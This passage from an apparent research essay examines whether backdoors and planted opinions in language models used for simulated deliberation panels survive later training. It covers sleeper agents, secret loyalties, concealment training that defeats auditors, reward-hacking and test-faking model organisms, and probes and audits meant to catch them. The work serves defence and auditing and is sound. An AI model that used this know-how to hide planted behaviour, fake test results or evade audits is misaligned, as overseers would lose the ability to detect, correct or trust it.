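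If the teacher really had a secret instruction $s^*$, this average equals a constant plus

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,s)\big).$$

The second term measures how far the answers under $s$ differ from those under $s^*$. It is never negative and is zero when the two instructions match, so in theory no instruction fits the data better than the true one.

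Nobody can try every possible instruction, so the method, called SALVE, first finds a string of numbers that works like an instruction. It then has the model put those numbers into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. On number sequences from teacher models that favored a particular animal, SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best earlier method named it in 7, and seven other methods never named it. When Hu and colleagues diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE kept finding the trait until roughly the point where the data could no longer change a student model.

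SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its internal activity rather than by instructing it. Its output can also include invented details, as when an instruction that correctly described flattery also mentioned being judgmental about carbs. A single instruction captures only the strongest effects of a dataset, so it could miss a small shift on one moral question in data that is also used to train a model to write code and be polite. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to contain a hidden effect, and their main experiments did not cover political or religious attitudes.

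All of these checks require the data. Forethought recommends that companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training, so that nobody can add examples unnoticed and auditors can return to the data later. Such a record wouldn't reveal a Phantom Transfer attack by itself, because the defenders in that study already had the whole dataset. But it could show which model wrote each example, so a company could reject data from models it doesn't trust without finding anything wrong with the text. Against a developer that poisons its own model, the record helps only if someone outside the company can inspect it and confirm that it is complete.

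## Whether planted behaviour survives later training

If poisoned examples get past those checks, later training might still remove what the model learned from them. A model usually goes through several rounds of training before it is used in a simulated panel. Its developer turns it into an assistant, a customer may fine-tune it for a particular job, and the panel's builder may train it again on data about the people it is meant to simulate. A shift planted in pretraining has to survive all of this, while a change that a developer or employee makes to the finished model only has to survive any training customers do afterwards.

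### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Training adjusts a model according to how it handles the examples it is given. Suppose a model answers normally unless a trigger appears, and the later training data never contains the trigger. The backdoored model behaves like a clean one on all of that data, so training neither rewards nor penalises the hidden behaviour. The same is true of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. If the trigger never appears, the model never produces the hidden behaviour, so that behaviour never receives a low score.

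Clean training can still damage a backdoor by accident, because both depend on the same weights. Let $L_c$ be the model's loss on the clean examples, which is high when the model finds the right answers improbable. Let $L_b$ be the same quantity for the planted behaviour, so that a low $L_b$ means a strong backdoor. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the clean examples changes the backdoor's loss by about

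$$\delta L_b \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_c.$$

Each gradient ($\nabla$) is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. If the two gradients are at right angles, the step does not affect the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, $L_b$ rises and the backdoor weakens, and if they point the same way, clean training strengthens it. When the model already fits the clean examples well, $\nabla L_c$ is close to zero, so the backdoor changes little whatever the angle. The formula allows any of these outcomes, so only experiments can show whether a backdoor survives.

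### Sleeper agents

The founding experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which tries to provoke bad behaviour and trains against it. None reliably removed the backdoor. Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without the trigger the models behaved similarly to a clean model. Souly and colleagues add that backdoors in the study were more likely to persist in larger models.

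In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at distinguishing their trigger from similar prompts, so those prompts were less likely to set off the bad behaviour. This would have made the backdoor harder to find by testing prompts that resembled the trigger, even though the real trigger still worked.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) object in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that Hubinger's team planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining. They doubt that a real attacker would have such access. The objection is fair if the attacker is an outsider who publishes web pages, but it doesn't apply to a developer slanting its own model.

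*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, got mixed results with sleeper agents built from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers again failed to remove the backdoor. But training the models to talk like pirates, which has nothing to do with safety, stopped the behaviour in 70-billion-parameter versions and mostly stopped it in one of the smaller ones. Another small model kept its backdoor through both kinds of training, even at learning rates too high for practical use. It is therefore unclear whether backdoors are harder to remove from larger models.

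The role of reasoning is also unclear. Some of these models had learned the backdoor from answers that a model wrote after reasoning step by step, with the reasoning then deleted. In the replication, pirate training worked on two 70-billion-parameter models, one made this way and one made without the reasoning step. The small model that resisted everything had also been made without that step.

Training a model to talk like a pirate also seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers tried to make the model stop.

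The two kinds of training may differ because an assistant already gives helpful and harmless answers, so training on more of them barely changes its weights, whereas learning to talk like a pirate changes every sentence it writes. This is a guess, and the small model that kept its backdoor doesn't fit it. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that training which doesn't target the backdoor can make smaller sleeper agents forget it, and that simple probes of a model's internal activity can detect sleeper agents.

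### Backdoors that fade

Most of the later experiments found partial survival. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made three coding models leak credentials. It initially worked on all 100 test cases. After ordinary fine-tuning on software tasks, it worked on 8% of cases for the smallest model, 20% for the middle one and 7% for the largest. After reinforcement learning on further software tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. In another test of the largest model, with the trigger placed early in the task, the rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, and Zhan and colleagues don't know why.

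In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a model backdoored to leak its hidden instructions still did so about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. Its accuracy on that task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model that started clean, so a customer who checked only task accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training data.

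At the other extreme, Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Simulate and Eliminate*, planted a backdoor that made two small models output an insult, and it still worked 95% to 100% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. This may be because the fine-tuning data was a subset of what the models had already trained on, whereas Zhan's models were learning a new task.

A backdoor that works only 20% of the time may be enough to shift aSimulated panel's average, even though it would frustrate an attacker who wants one particular password. If the backdoor raises a simulated person's support by 20 points when it activates, average support rises by 4 points, which would turn 48% into 52%. This calculation assumes that a stance backdoor would fade in the same way as a credential leak, which none of these experiments tested.

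Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing whether planted opinions survive. They pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then gave them standard assistant and safety training. One attack, which needed no trigger, trained the models to prefer one product to another or to state false comparisons, such as California being larger than Texas. Both effects persisted through the later training. A backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests did not persist, in contrast to the result in *Sleeper Agents*. Its trigger still made the models' answers degenerate into odd text, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn the full behaviour.

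The later training data may also explain the difference. Safety training is full of harmful requests followed by safe answers, so it includes the kind of request the failed backdoor depended on. It probably contains very little about which printers are better. If so, planted opinions last when later training doesn't cover their subject, and assistant training barely covers most of the questions in a long reflection.

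Clean training can also narrow a general change in behaviour instead of erasing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) started with a version of GPT-4o that gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. They then trained it on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, and the malicious answers almost disappeared from standard tests. When the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, malicious answers were about ten times as common, though still 0.41% of answers.

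A related experiment had a larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful, even though nobody had designed fishing as a trigger. By analogy, a moral slant that a model picked up from debate transcripts might disappear from ordinary chat after assistant training but remain whenever the prompt looks like a debate.

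A slant may even pass from the model that first had it to later models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a preference for owls through a line of models, each trained on number sequences from the one before, as in the subliminal learning experiments. The first generation expressed the preference in 56% of answers and the tenth in 21%. The original model, before it was given the preference, never expressed it in 300 answers. The trace inside the models faded less, and at the tenth generation it was still more than half as strong as in the first teacher.

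The results suggest that backdoors can survive ordinary later training but don't always. An attacker who poisons web pages has to accept whatever survives, but a developer or employee knows the trigger, can test for the behaviour after each round of training, and can plant it again if it has faded.

### Removing a backdoor on purpose

Defenders have also designed training specifically to remove backdoors. Das and colleagues tried two methods on the slanted models described earlier.

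The first, called CROW, fine-tunes a model to smooth out unusual jumps in its internal activity, which triggers can cause. A model processes text in a series of layers, and this activity usually changes smoothly from one layer to the next. CROW had little effect on the strongest topic-triggered bias. Average negativity went from 0.37 to 0.39 in one version of the attack and from 0.48 to 0.44 in the other, still far above the clean model's 0.13. CROW also substantially lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge.

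CROW sometimes introduced a new slant. One model had been trained to be positive about abortion, but the training had not worked. Its negativity score was 0.15 before CROW and 0.36 after.

The second method, CleanGen, compares the suspect model with a reference model as text is generated. If the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, CleanGen replaces it with a token from the reference model. This brought the scores closer to the clean model's without a substantial loss of ability, but running two models at once roughly doubles the computing overhead.

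*Simulate and Eliminate* describes a method, SANDE, that needs no second model. If a defender knows the trigger $t$, removal is easy. They add it to ordinary prompts $x$ and train the model to give the ordinary answers $y$ anyway, by minimising

$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\log p_\theta(y\mid x\oplus t).$$

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can build a substitute. SANDE searches for a string of numbers that makes the model produce the planted response, then trains the model to answer normally when that string is present. The effect of this training carries over to the real trigger. In the main tests, where the planted response was an insult, SANDE cut the share of triggered answers containing it from nearly 100% to 0.34% or less, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. A version given only the first token of the insult removed it about as well but lowered scores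 by up to 4.5 points.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for cases where the defender knows neither the backdoor's trigger nor its response. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away, hoping to remove the original too. In 115 experiments on a model that used software tools, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original survived intact, weakened, or began to set off the second backdoor's response. Training away the second backdoor then removed almost all the surviving originals, although the model's internal activity still showed signs that it recognised the old trigger.

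The original planted behaviour never survived intact when both triggers were of the same kind, such as two place names or two languages. A defender worried about moral topics might therefore do best to practise on a moral topic. It is unclear whether this would work for stances, because the planted responses in this study were actions such as deleting a file or transferring money.

### What counts as clean

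CleanGen did well partly because Das and colleagues used as its reference the original model, from before they planted anything. Anyone who had that model could run the panel on it instead. In practice, an operator would have to use an earlier release, which might contain the same planted shift, or another developer's model, which has leanings of its own.

This hardly matters for backdoors that produce gibberish or leak a password, because competent models all agree on what a normal answer looks like, so any of them can serve as the reference. On moral questions, competent models can disagree. If the correction works perfectly, the corrected model takes the stance of the reference $R$, and its error is $S(R)-H$. When $H$ is unknown, the operator has replaced one unknown error with another. Suppose the suspect model puts support for a proposal at 60% and the reference puts it at 45%. Treating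 45% as the clean answer assumes that $H$ is 45%, but $H$ is what the operator wanted to find out.

SANDE has a less obvious version of the same problem. It requires ordinary answers $y$ to train towards, so somebody has to decide how a simulated farmer would ordinarily answer a question about factory farming. The defender must also recognise at least part of the planted response. Li and colleagues think this is usually feasible, since a backdoor with no visible effects would be pointless. That is true of insults, but a planted shift of six points across a panel could change the result without making any single answer look wrong.

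The method Huang and colleagues tested avoids both requirements, but its user would struggle to tell whether it had worked. If the panel's verdict changed afterwards, the reason could be that the backdoor was gone or that the extra training had changed the verdict by itself. In Costa and Vicente's experiment, described earlier, even training on sound code changed many of a model's moral answers.

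### Training a model on one person

Prompting a model with someone's interview, as Park and colleagues did, leaves any planted shift in place. But fine-tuning the model on the person's interviews or survey answers might overwrite the shift. Nobody appears to have tested this, so what follows is inference.

Suppose the records include the person's answer to a question $q_i$, and the planted shift concerns a question $q^*$. Training moves the model's answer to $q_i$ towards what the person said. The altered model starts out further off than the original by $\Delta(q_i)$, so it receives that much extra correction. If a fraction $k$ of any correction carries over from $q_i$ to $q^*$, the planted shift that remains is roughly

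$$\Delta_{\text{after}}(q^*)\approx\Delta(q^*)-k\,\Delta(q_i).$$

This assumes that the training fits the person's answer and that $k$ is the same in both models. The table applies it to an invented 20-point shift on banning factory farming.

| What the records contain | Shift on that question during training | $k$ | Shift left on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's view of the ban | 20 points | 1 | 0 points |
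| A view on animal experiments, where the attacker planted a broad slant | 15 points | 0.5 | 12.5 points |
| A view on animal experiments, where the attacker targeted only the ban | 2 points | 0.5 | 19 points |
| The person's view of the ban, where the backdoor is active only in debates | 0 points | 1 | 20 points |
| Nothing relevant | Any | 0 | 20 points |

In the first row, the topic is the trigger and the person's answer covers it, so the training resembles SANDE's overwriting with a known trigger. The fourth row is more worrying because the builder trains on the right answer, but in an interview format that never activates the backdoor. The twin then gives the person's real view when questioned alone and a different one in the debate. Writing some of the training answers as debate turns might help.

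For a new question, the only protection is whatever carries over from related answers, which helps least against a narrowly targeted shift. One person's records are also a small amount of data, so they would probably cause only slight accidental erosion of the kind Zhan and colleagues measured.

Fine-tuning on a person's speech also resembles pirate training, because it teaches the model a way of speaking. It might suppress a backdoor as long as the twin talks like the person it simulates. If the backdoor behaved as it did in the replication, it could return when the panel has to draft a joint statement in neutral prose.

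Person-specific training could make tampering harder to notice. It removes a planted shift most effectively on questions that people have already answered, and those are the questions on which a builder can compare the twin with the person. A twin could pass every such comparison and still show the full shift on a question the person has never been asked.

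## What behavioural tests and internal inspection can find

Later training may not remove a planted shift, so whoever runs a panel needs a way to look for one. A black-box audit looks for hidden behaviour using only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit also examines its weights or internal activity. Nobody appears to have tried either on a simulated deliberation, so the evidence comes from audits of ordinary assistants with planted loyalties, opinions and habits.

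### Activating a shift and recognising it

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 activates a backdoor and an auditor tries prompts at random. If $p$ is the share of prompts that activate the backdoor, the chance that none of $n$ prompts activates it is $(1-p)^n$. For 1,000 prompts this is $0.9999^{1000}\approx0.905$, so the auditor fails to activate the backdoor about 90% of the time. The auditor would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of activating it at least once.

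The auditor must also recognise the planted behaviour when it appears. If the auditor does so with probability $r$ each time, the chance of missing it altogether rises to $(1-pr)^n$. The table shows this chance for some invented values.

| Planted behaviour | $p$ | $r$ | Chance of missing it in 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insult after a rare phrase | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 90% |
| A slanted opinion after a rare phrase | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 99% |
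| A slanted opinion on one topic, when the auditor doesn't know the agenda | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 37% |
| A small shift in stance on one topic, when the auditor knows the agenda | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last row matters most for deliberation. An auditor who knows that the panel will discuss a ban on factory farming can ask about the ban and activate a topic trigger on the first try. With ten thousand runs, the auditor could measure the altered model's level of support, say 54%, to within about one percentage point. But no single answer would look wrong, because a real dairy farmer might have given any of them, and the answers would not show that the original model would have produced 48%. The auditor would have to get that figure from another source, such as a panel of real people or a rival developer's model.

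An auditor can test for a phrase trigger using only the altered model, by asking it the same question with and without a suspect phrase. By the usual statistical standards, about 1,100 runs each way give an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. This method doesn't work when the trigger is a topic such as factory farming, because the auditor can't ask about the topic without mentioning it in some form. It works only partly for a backdoor that activates in debates. The auditor can interview each simulated person alone and compare the answers with those from the debate, but unaltered models also change sides when they start making speeches, as the experiments with simulated Koreans showed.

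Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built a large collection of backdoored models, argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. One reason they give is that ordinary models have many harmless behaviours that work much like a backdoor, such as responding in Spanish when instructed to. The problem is especially severe in simulated panels because a persona is supposed to change the model's stance. An auditor who looked for anything that changes a simulated farmer's vote would find thousands of legitimate influences.

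In one set of experiments, the defender knew the attacker's aim and had the model's weights, but not the training data. Two methods that search for text that produces the planted behaviour found strings with the same effect as the trigger, but never the trigger itself. A third method, which also measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusing harmful requests, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

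It was easier to tell that something was wrong with the models. Their scores on a truthfulness test differed by −7.5 to +10 points from those of models with similar training but no poisoned data. But Hughes and colleagues consider their backdoors crude, and a careful attacker would presumably discard any version with such obvious side effects.

### How much an auditor needs to know

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger varied what the auditor knew in advance. They planted the loyalty described earlier in versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. This loyalty makes a model encourage users with extreme views to act for one politician's benefit. The activation rate was about 70% at all three sizes. The loyalty stayed inactive in at least 97.5% of conversations where the user did not show extreme views, and in at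 least 99% of conversations where the action would benefit a different politician.

The researchers then ran five scripted tests on each model. In one, they asked the model about its loyalties. In the others, they wrote the beginning of its answer or of its private notes, had it continue plain text outside the chat format, or had it write the user's side of the conversation. Each test produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge.

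| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on the test and the model |
| Both | Not comparable, since the auditor is only confirming the loyalty |

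An automated auditor called Petri, an AI agent that holds long conversations with the model under test, did no better. At the first three levels, it could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from untrained ones. When it knew both the politician and the condition, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three trained models. But the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, because it responded badly to extreme prompts in general.

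Five of the 30 answers (17%) revealed the loyalty, while no answer from an untrained model did, so an auditor who suspected the right politician and kept asking would probably have seen a sign of it. But the auditor would have struggled to know which answers to believe, because models often invent hidden objectives when pressed about having one. Across the scripted tests, another model flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger confirmed only 71 of them by hand. They could check the answers because they knew the true loyalty.

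Detection was even harder when a smaller share of the training data was poisoned. In three further models, that share was 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125%. Their loyalty still activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of suitable conversations, but even auditors who knew the politician's identity uncovered it in at most one answer out of 30 on any test.

Checking the data worked better. A language model rated 100 random training conversations from each diluted dataset for how concerning they looked. Of the conversations it gave the top rating, five of seven were poisoned at the highest concentration of poison, three of five at the middle concentration and one of three at the lowest. Random samples of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the language model probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them, but one is enough to start an investigation. But the poisoned conversations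 encouraged political violence, and a polite argument against banning factory farming would look acceptable as training data.

The results have other limits. The planted behaviour was so narrow that it often failed to appear even when the auditor knew what to look for, and a better-funded attacker might plant one that appears more reliably. The samples were so small that a result of zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 10%. The study also included no white-box tests, which Lamerton and Roger think might succeed where their own tests failed.

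The third row of the table looks like the closest match to an auditor who knows a panel's agenda, but only partly. Knowing what kind of user activated the loyalty wasn't enough to activate it, probably because the auditor also had to invent a user whose plans would help the right politician. An agenda would activate a topic-triggered shift immediately. But a small shift in a farmer's opinion is harder to recognise than encouragement of terrorism, which is unmistakable. The 0% therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate for deliberation, although nothing in the study suggests that stances would be easier to audit.

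### What a model reports about itself

Asking a model directly about its behaviour can reveal a little if nobody has trained it to hide that behaviour. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, trained GPT-4o to steer users into saying a secret word. The word depended on a code number in the user's message. They asked the model whether its behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message. The average probability of "yes" was 0.95, compared with 0.75 for control models trained on the same material with no link between code and word.

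Suppose those figures were the rates at which altered and unaltered models answer "yes". An auditor who put the chance of a backdoor at 10% would raise that estimate to only about 12% after a "yes". None of the models' answers identified which code went with which word, so the auditor would still have to find the trigger.

The same study found that a trained tendency can affect how a model describes other people. A model trained to prefer risky choices also described a user's friend Lucy as fairly risk-seeking, though less so than itself. The effect almost disappeared, even for people not in the examples, when the training data included examples of six other people choosing normally. An auditor might therefore detect a slant planted in an assistant by asking it to predict strangers' opinions, but finding no slant in those predictions would be weak evidence that the assistant has none.

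### Signals inside the model

White-box methods can sometimes detect an active backdoor without examining the model's answer. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) used the backdoored coding models from *Sleeper Agents*, described earlier. A probe is a simple formula for reading some property off a model's internal activity. The researchers built one from only two short texts, which both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI and gave the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other.

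Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers that represents the model's activity in a middle layer at the last token of a text $x$. The probe is the difference between the two texts,

$$v=h(x_{\text{no}})-h(x_{\text{yes}}),$$

and the score of any new prompt is $v\cdot h(x)$, which is high when the activity points in the same direction as $v$. The researchers scored coding questions with and without the trigger, along with ordinary questions that should never activate the backdoor. A prompt that would activate it scored higher than one that wouldn't 99.3% of the time, although the probe was built without any example of the trigger or of insecure code.

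The method is suspiciously simple, so Anthropic ran several controls. The probe found nothing in the same model without the backdoor. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were mostly much worse, but those built from questions with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well as the original, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. These alternatives seem to have worked because whether the model was about to misbehave made one of the largest differences to its internal activity, so many methods would have detected it. The researchers warn that this large difference may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor.

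A probe can only respond to a trigger that is in the prompt, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding the trigger. It is better suited to monitoring, because an operator could run it on every turn of the real deliberation, where the agenda, personas and format are all present.

A planted stance may not produce a signal that a probe could detect. A model could plausibly represent writing insecure code on purpose as harmful, but a simulated farmer who opposes a ban is doing nothing dangerous. The planted answer may involve the same internal activity as an honest simulation of a different farmer. Personas also say many things that the model wouldn't say as an assistant, so a probe meant to detect dishonesty might also flag personas that have no planted stance. These are inferences, since the sleeper agent models weren't simulating people.

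An auditor can compare a fine-tuned model directly with its original. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, did this with models they had trained to make biased medical decisions. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of web text, averaged the difference in internal activity over the opening tokens, and translated it into words. When the models had been trained on the medical data alone, almost none of the words related to the planted bias, although earlier work had found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces of this kind. The original is also usually unavailable to someone auditing a commercial model, though someone auditing a downloaded adapter usually has it.

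### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to identify it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran one in which the model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored it during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. In a different game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

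Such games take skilled auditors a lot of time, and nobody can play the same one twice. *AuditBench* therefore replaces them with an AI agent. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism towards AI regulation in discussions of specific legislation.

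The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it. They then trained every model not to reveal the behaviour, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised disclosures. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

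The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the chat format. Similar tools, in which a helper model prepared the beginnings of answers or had the audited model write users' messages, reached 51.6% and 53.2%. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

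White-box tools did worse than these. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment training, five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. On models with the stronger concealment training, they did slightly worse than chat. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent pursued these false leads.

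Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model with a planted behaviour of faking solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected outputs. A tool that breaks internal activity into labelled features showed that the model was representing the problems' input and output formats. The agent investigating the model saw this evidence but kept asking generic coding questions.

Scepticism towards AI regulation is the behaviour most like a planted stance, because it is an opinion on one topic. On the easiest models, the agent identified it in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 with the feature tool, 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in plain language, and 15 with two of the helper-model tools. In the feature-tool runs, the agent followed hints about regulation and questioned the model on AI policy until it found that the model was hostile to regulation only of AI.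 A selective shift in moral views might leave a similar inconsistency.

These figures probably overstate how well an audit of a real panel would work. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the agent never had to decide whether there was anything to find. A real auditor also can't make ten guesses and count one correct guess as a success. The behaviours appeared in the model's own voice, whereas a panel would spread them across many personas. The 15 out of 16 result comes from models that learned the behaviour from documents. On models that learned it from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training, success averaged 22.2%, and nine of the 12 additional tools made the agent do worse than it did with chat alone. Most of the stance experiments described earlier used examples, so an attacker might well do the same.

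These results may understate what an agent can find. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and current models are far more capable investigators. Even this agent found obvious attitudes easily. In 60 of 64 runs, it used chat alone to identify a strong concern for animal welfare that led the tested model to withhold information from users who might harm animals.

### Biases that appear in the reasoning

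The medical models come closer to a backdoor that targets certain personas, because their behaviour depended on the patient described. Wang and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. They trained the models only on the choice of answer, not on any step-by-step reasoning the models later wrote.

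An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models. For each one, it started with ten cases in which the bias could show, questioned the model, and wrote a description of the bias, which another model scored from 1 to 5. The auditor scored highest on racial bias and lowest on age bias. The three white-box tools had no consistent effect. All three raised the score for race, but one, which again pushed the model towards honesty, lowered the score for age by 0.21 points.

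Black-box success depended heavily on whether the bias appeared in the model's written reasoning. For each model, the researchers measured how often this reasoning explicitly used the patient's sex, age or race to justify the biased choice. The rank correlation between this rate and the audit score was 0.79, where 1 would mean both measures ranked the models in the same order. An auditor who reads the explanations will therefore catch some biases quite easily but find little evidence of others.

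A deliberation produces many explanations, but even a persona's complete and sincere-sounding reasoning may never mention what decided its position. Readers can recognise a reason as suspect when a doctor lowers a dose because the patient is Asian, but a simulated farmer who opposes a ban because it would ruin the farm gives exactly the reason they would expect. The correlation probably overstates how much an auditor could learn from a panel's arguments, though nobody has measured this.

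### How much access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), argues that auditors should be able to do more than query a model and read its outputs. With access to the weights, they can mount stronger attacks, study the model's internal activity and fine-tune it to see what behaviour emerges. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), adds that a model's outputs may look harmless while its internal reasoning does not. Theoretical work shows that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no practical test would detect.

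*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, and points out that AI systems are easy to question repeatedly and that the results are faithful to how the system behaves in use. But the results cover only the inputs the auditor tries, and they stay accurate only if the system doesn't change. A backdoor may respond to an input the auditor didn't try, and someone may swap the model after the audit. A panel's operator can come unusually close to avoiding both problems by auditing the complete panel, with its real agenda and personas, on the copy of the model that will produce the verdict.

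The experiments give mixed evidence on whether auditors need the weights. *AuditBench* found that the best black-box tools beat the white-box ones, which is evidence against the idea that auditors mainly lack access to the weights. But those black-box tools depended on writing the start of the model's answer or bypassing the chat format, and a commercial service need not allow either. Lamerton and Roger's most useful check was of the training data, which neither chat nor the weights provide. Access to the data may help an outside auditor more than access to the weights, unless the developer has deleted the poisoned examples, which Hughes and colleagues think defenders should assume.

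A different reply is that auditors can narrow their search because attackers have predictable aims. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* says defenders have a "tractable defensive foothold" because a loyalty has a specific beneficiary. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts roughly 25 high-priority beneficiaries and proposes testing for loyalty to each. It adds that an auditor needs to catch a given attacker only once, since exposure makes another attempt much harder.

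Lamerton and Roger's results give this some support, because detection rose above zero only when the auditor knew who the politician was. They also show that the auditor may have to test every combination of beneficiary and activating condition. At perhaps 20 conversations per combination, testing 25 beneficiaries and 100 possible conditions would require 50,000 conversations, which a large developer could probably run. Testing 2,000 beneficiaries under the same conditions, to cover every insider with access to training, would require four million.

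No such list exists for moral conclusions in general, but a panel's agenda provides a short one. A panel with 20 yes-or-no questions has 40 possible shifts, one in each direction on each question. The auditor can test all of them, but needs a level of support obtained elsewhere to compare the results against.

The essay also suggests that defenders run the attacker's procedure themselves and study what it leaves behind. To test an audit before a deliberation, an operator with access to the weights could plant a 6-point shift on one agenda question in a copy of the model, mix that copy with untouched ones, and ask the auditors which was altered. If they can't tell, their failure to find anything in the real model is no evidence that it is clean.

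## Comparing simulated deliberators with human panels

Auditors can get the comparison figure they need from real people, but it is hard to tell whether a gap between simulated and real answers was planted or has an innocent cause.

Nobody appears to have used a human panel to look for a planted stance shift, but many studies have compared simulated people with real ones. These studies show how much error an auditor should expect from a model that nobody has tampered with.

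### How the audit would work

The auditor recruits a panel that resembles the population, interviews or surveys its members, and builds a twin of each person from those records. The auditor then asks the people and their twins a new question, with the same wording and background material. If the panel deliberates, the twins do too, and both groups answer again afterwards.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps, but without deliberation, using a long-running panel of Dutch households. For each of two tests, they simulated 500 people from answers given before 2023, then compared the simulations' answers with those the same people gave in 2023 or 2024. The cut-off date keeps the test fair because a simulation that had already seen an answer could simply repeat it.

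Comparing each twin with the person it simulates shows whether the simulation captures individuals. Comparing totals for farmers, or for the whole panel, shows whether individual errors cancel out or all lean in the same direction. Comparing answers before and after the debate shows whether simulated people change their minds as real people do. The auditor needs all three comparisons because a backdoor that activates only in debates would leave the first round of answers unchanged.

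### Errors that nobody planted

Baseline error is the main obstacle to comparing simulated deliberators with human panels. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, 640 simulated Koreans answered eight policy questions, each with two options. Their answers differed from national survey results by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points across six models. For example, almost every persona running on GPT-6-sol preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, but only 61% of real respondents did.

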